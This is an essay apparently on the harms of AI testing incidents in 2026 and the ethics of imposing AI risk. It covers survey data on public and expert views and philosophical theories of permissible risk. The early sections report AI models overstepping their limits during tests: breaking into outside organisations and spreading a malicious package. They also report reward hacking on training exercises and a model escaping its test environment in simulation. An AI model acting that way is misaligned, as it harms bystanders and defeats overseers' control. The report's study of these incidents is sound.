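| Three organisations that Claude models broke into | April onwards | Not stated | Up to about four months | Help with repairs for the two that Anthropic reached first |
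| Third parties in Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Not stated | At least six months | Not stated |

Anthropic's July account mentions no payment to the three organisations. It also shows that counting organisations understates how many people were affected. Claude's malicious package ran on 15 computer systems, only one of which belonged to the security company. The people whose records were in the first company's database had given their data to that company, not to Anthropic.

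### Safer after release than before

These incidents harmed outsiders rather than early users because the AI systems failed in testing, before customers could use them in that form. OpenAI says the July attack did not affect its customers' data or its products, and Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to customer data.

Outsiders were also less protected from the models during testing than they would have been after a release. Both developers had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main attacks.

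Public bodies make these choices too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. In this case the model had been given internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Someone who maintains open-source software came under pressure during the testing. A public body may have better reasons than a company for running such a test, but that doesn't help a bystander who never agreed to take part.

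### What the developers lost

OpenAI's most visible cost was the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that the investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. At its reported third-quarter revenue, OpenAI takes in $15 million in about three hours, and the $100 million that Delangue asked for in less than a day. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, since it could have taken the processor time from its research budget.

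OpenAI also lost research time and the research model that had led the attack. It stopped all work with the model and locked its files away. Engineers rebuilt parts of the research network, and stricter new controls slowed other projects. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the attack to affect its share price when it went public.

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic much. Its shares rose on their first day of trading in November, less than four months after it disclosed the break-ins. The attack did not ruin its main victim, Hugging Face, either. Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $13 billion seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Fortune. Nobody knows what either company would have been worth without the incidents.

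### From small harms to large ones

The known victims lost data, credentials and working time. The losses were no worse partly because of luck, and partly because the agents were acting only to finish their tests, not to make money or cause destruction. Security experts told Forlini that similar agents could get into a bank or a hospital. If one got into a hospital, the seriously ill, who have the most to gain from early acceptance, would be among the first to suffer from a limited failure.

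The incidents provide little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. In its first search, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of the 141,006 runs where it could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the malicious-package incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The same behaviour can look very rare or very common depending on which situations one counts. None of these figures measures the chance that a much more capable system would try to seize control, or that it would succeed.

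The public record is also incomplete, because it depends heavily on what developers look for and disclose. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the July attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June.

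One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The claim that it was a warning shot is easier to support than the claim that it might be the last. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find victims who would otherwise have known nothing, and both companies changed how they test models. The accidents were small enough for the companies to learn from them.

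### The price of holding back

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It said it had "incurred great cost", according to Fortune (2026), but gave no figure in the reported statement. Its largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI later wrote that many projects involving its Astra models remained paused until they met new security standards. It stopped training its most capable models again in September and restarted on 1 October.

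There seems to be no public estimate of how much these pauses harmed people outside the company. An upper limit is about 2.4 million deaths, which assumes that 170,000 people die each day and that a two-week pause delayed a cure for all causes of death by two weeks. The true number could be close to zero, because OpenAI paused only part of its work, other companies were also developing AI, and cures do not always depend on better models. Nobody has identified a patient who lost a treatment because of the pauses.

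Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026 in response to the July incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports, but it had already begun slowing down. Anthropic says that in April it stopped changing its training exercises for about a month because the models had found ways to cheat on some of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, so customers lost whatever those engineers would otherwise have built. If the engineers were away for two or three months, that amounts to 25 to 38 person-years of product work.

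Anthropic has some evidence of what it gained from the April freeze. It deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's released models, and the same model before this training, did not behave as badly. The experiment used a high concentration of bad exercises, so it can't show how many real attacks the freeze prevented. But it suggests that outsiders got some of the benefit, while Anthropic and its customers bore most of the burden.

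Pauses can also delay safety work. After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. It uses such tests to learn which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI tried to limit the delay by moving safety and alignment projects to its more secure systems first. In the timing models, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work continues in the meantime.

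OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers more directly, but they still had GPT-6 Astra and rival products, so they lost the difference in value between the new model and the best one they could already use. Suppose GPT-6.1 would have made chatbots 5% more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the value of chatbots to the average American user at $124.50 a month, so each month's delay would cost that user about $6, or roughly $700 million across all American users. Half of users would lose about 55 cents or less. The 5% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out businesses and any harm users would have suffered from a model that was less honest about what it had done. Still, it suggests that most of the loss would fall on a minority of heavy users.

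The restrictions on hacking features also harmed Hugging Face. When its staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. It doesn't say how much time it lost before switching, and it stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

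Hugging Face could run a large model on its own computers. One reader of the disclosure asked what smaller companies with less computing power should do if they were attacked, and another replied that four small machines would be enough. A company would still need to have those machines ready and someone who knew how to use them. OpenAI's programme for security teams offers another way round the filters, but Hugging Face joined it only after OpenAI's own agents had broken in.

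## What experts and the public say about exposure, acceptable risk and who should decide

None of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had agreed to the tests that harmed them. In late 2025, before the first of those break-ins, 272 experts rated how exposed different groups were to AI's dangers and how responsible each group was for dealing with them. The groups they rated most exposed were different from those they rated most responsible.

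### How experts rated exposure and responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study of experts, a survey in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

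The experts considered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

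The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and hacking, their average estimate was 21.5%, which they thought cost-effective precautions would lower to 12%. For AI that pursues its own goals, the risk closest to a failed alignment solution, they thought such precautions would lower the chance from about 17% to 9%.

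These are estimates of catastrophe, not extinction, and a disaster could count as catastrophic while leaving most of the world untouched. Hurricane Katrina, for example, did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

The experts also rated each group's vulnerability from 1 to 5, based on how much the group depends on AI and how badly it would suffer. AI users and people whom AI affects even if they do not use it had median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI typically had 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power or data mostly had 2. The ratings for responsibility were nearly the reverse, with general-purpose developers and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) at 4 or 5 on most risks and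 affected members of the public at 2 or 3.

A rating of 3 or 4 for developers makes sense only if the experts mostly had survivable harms in mind. The researchers explain that developers face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage, but not the direct harms that users and bystanders suffer. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern.

The study cannot show whether the poor or the sick are more exposed than the rest of the public, because it puts everyone AI affects into one group. It also included few experts in poor countries. Of the 211 who gave their region, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

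*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary for the MIT AI Risk Repository, calls the mismatch a "responsibility gap" but adds that other industries have one too. Airline passengers die in crashes, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Strict standards and legal penalties enforce that responsibility in aviation, but comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

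Developers also vary in how openly they discuss the risks they create. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk of AI, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only companies that were publicly traded in December 2025, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which often discuss misalignment.

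The Delphi researchers stress that their percentages summarise what the panel believed, not how often such disasters happen. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

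The panel's answers concern only the error of accepting a solution too early. Nobody asked the experts how AI might benefit people or how a delay would harm them, so an expert who rated the public as highly vulnerable to AI could also have thought that many patients would die without it.

### What chance of catastrophe the public would accept

Few surveys ask the public to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits. Michael Noetel, a psychologist who also worked on the Delphi study, and his colleagues asked 933 Australians to do so, as he reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026). Their technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

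Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays. Noetel's article summarises these questions without giving their exact wording, so "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or the death of everyone.

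The first offer, a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for 20 extra years of life, would raise the average person's life expectancy. That person has 40 years left in Bostrom's model, and accepting would give them 0.99 × 60, or about 59 years, assuming the catastrophe would kill them. Respondents who refused may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or thought the end of humanity much worse than their own death. Some may have treated 1% as a much larger risk.

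The ten-year delay is a better test of the timing models. It would raise the chance of a successful launch by 4.5 percentage points, from 95% to 99.5%. If success brought the very long lives that Bostrom assumes, anyone with more than about a 4.5% chance of dying during the ten years would be better off with an immediate launch. In rich countries, the risk of dying within ten years passes that level when people are in their fifties.

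People aged 55 and over make up more than a third of Australian adults. If the sample matched the population, at least two in five people in this age group must have supported the delay, even if everyone who did not support it was 55 or over. Many older Australians therefore supported a delay that, according to the model, was against their interest.

But the 1,400 years were not guaranteed. If success added only 20 years of life, the average person could expect about 57 more years with an immediate launch and 55 with the delay. The difference is small enough that a little concern for other people could reverse the choice.

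Noetel's headline comes from another result, that 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Airliners kill about 150 people a year, and he calculates that experts' estimates make AI at least 4,000 times as dangerous, as if five large airliners crashed every day. Those crashes would kill about 1,600 people a day, so a working system that prevented 1% of the 170,000 daily deaths Bostrom cites would save as many lives as those crashes would take. This comparison uses Noetel's lowest figure for the danger and leaves out future generations. Still, it shows that the 94% result cannot settle how long to wait, because respondents did not say what they would give up to make AI that safe.

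### Whether people want AI to slow down

More surveys cover the pace of AI development than cover acceptable risk. The most detailed is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 Americans. The institute is an advocacy group that in 2023 called for a pause in training powerful AI systems. Its summary of the results, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe, and only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

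Other polls followed in September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, since most thought that the country had to stay ahead of China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a poll that the research company Public First ran for Politico in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported another poll later that month, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives its main figures.

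| Where and when | Sample | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support for an "immediate pause" until safety is proven | 64% in favour |
| Six Western countries, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each | Whether AI is advanced enough and needs a pause, or should continue for its large benefits | 45–51% for a pause, 31–40% for continuing |
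| United States, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| United States, 24–28 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |

Australians hold similar views to Americans. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast and 46% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

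The September 2026 polls came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, so some of the concern may fade. But the Future of Life Institute had found strong support for a pause nine months earlier, so the concern predates the attack.

A person can want AI to slow down without worrying about alignment. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver who spoke about the AP-NORC poll, said he mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A perfect alignment solution would not reassure him, since a truck that did what its owner intended would still replace him. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. But about eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, a concern much closer to the alignment problem.

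### Do the old, the sick and the poor want it sooner?

Bostrom's argument predicts that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should favour earlier acceptance. None of these surveys reports its results by health, so they don't test the prediction for the sick. Pierson's essay gives the view of one woman at high risk of cancer, who wants AI to slow down, but pollsters have apparently not asked a large group of seriously ill people whether they agree.

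The evidence on age is mixed. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Bostrom would predict a gap in this direction, but most older people still thought AI was moving too fast, and they may worry less simply because they think the danger is smaller. When Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, asked 1,413 adults whether AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades, 32% of those aged 25–34 said it did, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over.

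In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, older adults were more wary of superhuman AI. Of all adults, 64% said it should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was known to be safe and controllable, and 45% of this group were 55 or older. About 38% of American adults are that old, so roughly three-quarters of the older adults held this view, compared with 57% of younger adults. CBS News found that views did not closely follow age.

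The Future of Life Institute's question is the most relevant of these because it was about AI far more capable than people, not AI in general. The answers count against the prediction, but not decisively. People who wanted to wait or never build such a system were also more likely to be women and to know little about AI, so age may not explain their answers.

The results by income are similar. In the Future of Life Institute's ranking of approaches to AI development by income group, an immediate pause was the second most popular among households earning under $50,000 a year. It was not in the top three among households earning over $100,000, whose first choice was to regulate AI like software. The institute's report gives only the order, so the differences in support could be small. Bostrom's argument is also strongest for people who lack food or basic medical care, and most American households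 earning $45,000 have both.

People in some middle-income countries are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In Ipsos polling reported in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. This is weak support for the prediction, because Ipsos recruits online and its respondents in such countries are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. It also asked about existing products, not about the risk of catastrophe. None of the polls on catastrophe or a pause covers a low-income country.

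These results do not refute Bostrom, who allows that people's stated preferences may differ from their self-interest because of what they believe about the risk or because they care about their grandchildren. If older people did want AI sooner, that would also be hard to interpret, since they might just think it is harmless. To separate these explanations, a survey would need to ask about each person's health, how dangerous they think AI is, whether they expect a cure to reach them in time, and whose interests they had in mind. Until there is such a survey, a company that hurries for the sake of dying patients is relying on its own judgment of what they need rather than on their stated wishes.

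### Who people want to decide

The Future of Life Institute also asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Respondents put international scientific organisations first, national regulatory agencies a close second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing AI fourth. Only those who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

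In other surveys, people favored a larger role for companies or had limited confidence in politicians. CBS News found that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. In the AP-NORC poll, Pointer reports, 23% thought Democrats would handle AI better, 21% preferred Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party. In Australia, only 23% of Noetel's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe.

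The experts in the Delphi study gave developers some of the highest ratings for responsibility, which is compatible with the American public's reluctance to let developers decide. Responsibility in that study meant having the duty and ability to deal with a risk, and having helped to cause it. A developer can meet all three conditions without being the right judge of when its own system is safe enough, just as drug companies do not approve their own medicines.

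In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted AI regulation to work like drug regulation, with extensive testing before release. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned that overly strict drug approval can harm dying patients.

The Americans' first choice also lacks the power they would give it, because no international scientific organisation can stop a company from launching an AI system. Creating one with that power would take a treaty or new national laws, and majority support in a poll would not by itself make its decisions legitimate.

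### What a survey answer can show

Small differences in wording can change how worried people appear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 American voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Android Central (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which most said AI might one day destroy humanity. The second question is easier to agree with, because something can be possible without being likely. In the six-country poll, 55–65% of people called the destruction of humanity a moderate risk, a substantial risk or almost inevitable, but only 12% on average called it almost inevitable.

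Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending an event at Harvard, whose median answer was 40–60%. The attendees had chosen to hear about the subject. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question asked them to imagine that AI development went unimpeded.

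Majority support for strict rules can disappear when people are offered a middle option. In Noetel's survey, Australians had to choose between managing AI's risks and driving innovation, and 72% chose managing risks. Minderoo (2025), a report by an Australian philanthropic foundation, describes discussion groups whose members could also choose "a balanced approach", with clear rules that still allowed innovation, and this was the clear favourite. Both results can be accurate, because most people want both safety and progress and give one up only when they have to choose.

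Some survey respondents support policies that exclude each other. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Because they judged each proposal separately, their answers don't show which one they would choose.

Extinction is also remote from most people's experience. Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk moved them least, while those about jobs and children moved them most. Answers about a 1% chance of catastrophe may therefore be less settled than answers about work or family.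 If people had to live with the choice, some would probably think harder and change their minds, though nobody knows in which direction.

Even a carefully considered survey answer is not consent. Someone who says they would accept a 1% risk has not agreed to a particular launch, usually knows nothing about the system or the company behind it, and cannot withdraw if the risk turns out to be 10%. Respondents also answer only for themselves, so the Australians who would take a 1% risk cannot accept it for those who refuse, and the 80% who would wait ten years cannot agree to the delay for patients who would die during it.

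## When it is permissible to impose such a risk on others

Driving to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, but almost nobody thinks the driver needs each pedestrian's permission. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a risk permissible, and their theories lead to different conclusions about a developer that releases a dangerous AI system, a developer that holds back a safe one, and a government that forbids a release.

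### Counting expected deaths

Häggström gives the example of a passenger travelling by taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint when deciding whether to release GPT-5, because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, eight billion lives were at stake, and Altman, unlike the taxi driver, had not asked for permission.

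The size of the stakes is less decisive than he suggests, because a powerful AI system could also do far more good than a faster taxi ride. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and reaching hospital five minutes sooner would raise their chance of survival from 50% to 60%. The expected number of survivors is 3.5 if the driver waits and 0.99 × 3.6, or about 3.56, if the driver jumps, so jumping is now slightly better by this measure. The patient's chance of survival rises by about nine percentage points, while everyone else's falls by one.

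An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utilitarians usually recommend the action with the highest expected value, so they treat deaths from early and late acceptance alike. Häggström's one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and at 170,000 deaths a day, 8,000 people die every 68 minutes. If a working system would end all death from its first day, delaying it by more than 68 minutes would lead to more expected deaths than taking that risk. For a 1% risk, or 80 million expected deaths, the break-even delay is 471 days. No system would end all death at once, so the real break-even delays are longer.

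The expected toll is higher still if one counts people who might live later. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁶ potential future people, which turns the one-in-a-million risk into 10 billion expected deaths, as many as the world now has in 161 years. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. The method then becomes unusable, because even crossing a street probably has a greater chance than that of starting a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start a world war. Häggström now regards future generations as an impractical detour in this debate, because AI might, by 2030, kill the people already alive.

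Relying on averages is also a problem when a gamble is taken only once. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts that averages work for seat belt rules. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, the rule will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year, because random variation evens out over many accidents. It can't even out over a single event that might end human life, such as a launch. Deaths from disease are more like road deaths. If a cure is certain to work, one can predict fairly well how many people would die because of a year's delay.

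Hansson also objects that adding up deaths ignores who bears the risk. In his example, a chemical factory has a gas leak that only one available repairman can fix. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Expected value favours sending him in, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. A long delay in AI would put seriously ill people in a similar position, because they would bear a large risk to protect billions of others from a smaller one. But the manager would be sending the repairman into danger, whereas the patients are already ill.

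### A 2% risk, taken repeatedly

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable. This changes what people would get in return for the risk, since Aaronson was thinking of discoveries such as a quantum theory of gravity. Someone hoping for a cure might accept more than 2%, and someone with little interest in physics much less.

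The parameter also doesn't determine whether to go ahead. One of Aaronson's readers argued that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%, in which case a person with a 2% limit should oppose the technology Aaronson was defending. Häggström doesn't reveal his limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts above 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a system.

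Even if every release stays within a set risk limit, the total risk grows with the number of releases. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below half at the 35th release (49.3%). To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

But the risks might not be independent. Suppose every developer uses the same alignment solution, and there is a 2% chance that it has a flaw that would kill everyone the first time anyone relied on it. The total risk is 2%, however many releases follow, because surviving the first release shows that the flaw is absent. A flaw that appears only in more capable systems is worse, since dozens of safe releases would be little evidence that the next one is safe. Companies therefore need to agree on a limit on the total risk from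 the whole series of releases, and to state what they think each safe release proves.

The risk of dying while waiting also accumulates. A person with a 2% chance of dying each year is more likely than not to die within 35 years, so a one-year delay that seems tolerable may not be if officials keep renewing it.

### A right not to be put at risk

Many people object to expected value because they think individuals have rights that no total benefit can override. A right not to be killed forbids murder, but it is less clear when it forbids an action that only might kill. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car or light a gas stove near other people.

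Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious remedy, which is to limit the right to risks above a threshold of, say, one in a million. People who believe in strong rights think that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, however little harm it does. If they set no minimum for harm, they have no principled way to set one for probability. Hansson concludes that any threshold would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

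*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) suggests considering how abnormal a harm would be, as well as how probable it is. When a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something unusual must have happened, such as a burst tyre. When someone fires a gun with one bullet in a million chambers and the bullet comes out, nothing unusual has happened, because that was always one of the possible results. A right against risk might therefore forbid firing the gun but allow driving, even if both were equally likely to kill. Deploying an AI system is more like firing the gun as long as its developers can only infer its goals from its behaviour. It would become more like driving if they understood the system well enough that a failure would need a special explanation.

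An action can also seem wrong when nobody gets hurt. Philosophers often imagine a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun does not fire and the friend never finds out. Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) examines the popular view that the risk itself harmed the friend. Others think the action was wrong because of how the man treated his friend.

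Some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In a report that Häggström quotes, they judged this very unlikely but recommended further work. The test went ahead in July 1945, and scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The project's leaders did not know that at the time, so the safe outcome does not show that they were right to proceed.

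Hansson makes the same point with an engineer who declines to strengthen a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single heavy load. If the bridge holds, her decision was right judged by its result, but that standard is useless to anyone who has to decide beforehand. So a developer can act wrongly by accepting an alignment solution too early even if nobody dies, and a developer that holds back a solution on good evidence that it is dangerous has not acted wrongly just because the solution turns out to work.

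Nozick doubted that compensation could, in general, make a risky action permissible. People would live in fear if anyone could attack them and pay afterwards, and no payment can compensate someone for their own death.

Nozick also considered what society owes people when it forbids them to take risks. If it bars a man with epilepsy from driving, it makes his life harder to keep others safe, and Nozick thought it should compensate him. He did not extend this to people who play Russian roulette on others, or to unusually dangerous manufacturing processes. An AI launch is more like the manufacturing process than driving to work, so his rule probably would not entitle the developer to compensation. But patients are not asking to endanger anyone, and much of the harm from a ban would fall on them. It is reasonable to extend the idea to them, for example by paying for medical research that does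 not depend on the forbidden system.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and looks for the conditions that override it. He first considers allowing any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody. This would let a factory poison its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk would be too strict, because it would forbid a stranger from driving across town when the pedestrians he endangers gain nothing from his trip.

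Hansson therefore looks at the whole system of risk-taking. Drivers endanger each other, but each also gets to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. One person may live near a factory whose products they never buy, while using products from a factory that endangers someone else. However, a system can benefit everyone slightly and still be unjust, as when poor workers do all the dangerous jobs and are only just better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final condition is that a risk must be part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage.

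Ambulances show how such a system can favour the sick. They drive fast through red lights and sometimes kill people. The public accepts this because anyone might need an ambulance one day. The driver who jumps a bridge for one heart patient imposes a similar risk, but without the rules, training and siren that make an ambulance's driving fair to everyone else on the road.

An early AI launch would be more like an ambulance service if its treatments reached everyone it endangered. Nothing guarantees this at present. A farmer in Malawi, for example, has no claim to the profits or the medicine. A binding promise to share both would help a developer meet Hansson's condition, which lowering the risk alone would not do. But Hansson does not say how large a risk a fair system may impose. We still have to estimate how long the farmer would live with and without a launch to know whether it works to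 his advantage.

Hansson's condition also requires a developer to give reasons that apply to each person, whereas ordinary risk analysis requires showing only that the total benefits outweigh the total risks. A developer therefore could not justify the risk to the farmer by pointing to cures for other people.

The same question applies to a policy of caution. Over a lifetime, most people gain from drug testing when they are healthy and may lose from it when they are ill, so strict testing can be fair even though it sometimes delays a good drug. A delay in AI could be fair in the same way to someone who expects to outlive the delay, but it is much harder to justify to someone who will die this year.

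### At someone else's discretion

Giving people a fair share of the benefits may not be enough to make it permissible to impose a risk on them. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested in their neighbourhood. One had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked them to join a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that the family had a legitimate complaint even though the boy was unhurt, and that later benefits from the cars would not remove it.

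Political philosophers in the republican tradition describe the problem as domination, or living under someone else's unchecked power. They give the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. On this account, imposing a risk on people dominates them when they depend on someone who can endanger them at will and with impunity, and whose power they cannot control. Arizona's light regulation attracted self-driving car companies that wanted to avoid California's stricter rules, and residents had no formal part in either the state's decision or the companies'.

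The description fits an AI developer that decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Domination can also occur between equals. Two drunk drivers on the same road dominate each other because each puts the other's life at risk, and two developers in a race could dominate each other for the same reason.

Maheshwari and Nyholm would add another condition to Hansson's, that an acceptable risk must not involve domination. Paying people does not meet this condition, because the company can still endanger them whenever it likes. Giving them a real chance to contest or influence the decision would be better. A company that promised half its profits to the world but kept sole control of the launch would therefore address much of Hansson's concern but do little to prevent domination.

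Their account has limits. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to a small risk without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits of such activities usually outweigh any domination involved, which leaves open whether a cure for most diseases could outweigh it too. Their account also does little to explain why it would be wrong to expose babies and animals to a reckless experiment, since the main objection on their behalf is not that it makes them unfree. A failed launch would kill babies as well as adults, so the case for protecting them needs another basis.

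Domination can also make late acceptance worse. A company that has the only working solution and is free to release or withhold it has power over every patient who needs a cure. The patients depend on its goodwill even if it plans to release the system next month. A government would have similar power if it could extend a ban indefinitely without giving reasons. Its power would be less arbitrary if the ban expired unless officials justified it again.

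### Each person's prospects

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare one person's objection with another's instead of adding up everybody's gains and losses. For risky actions, they disagree about whether to judge a person's objection by that person's prospects before the action (*ex ante*) or by what actually happens to them (*ex post*).

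In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* version of contractualism. In his best-known example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second vaccine, because each child should prefer that small risk to a certain limp. About 1,000 children would die as a result, however. An *ex post* contractualist would compare the objection of a child who dies with that of a child who limps, and would choose the first vaccine because death is much worse.

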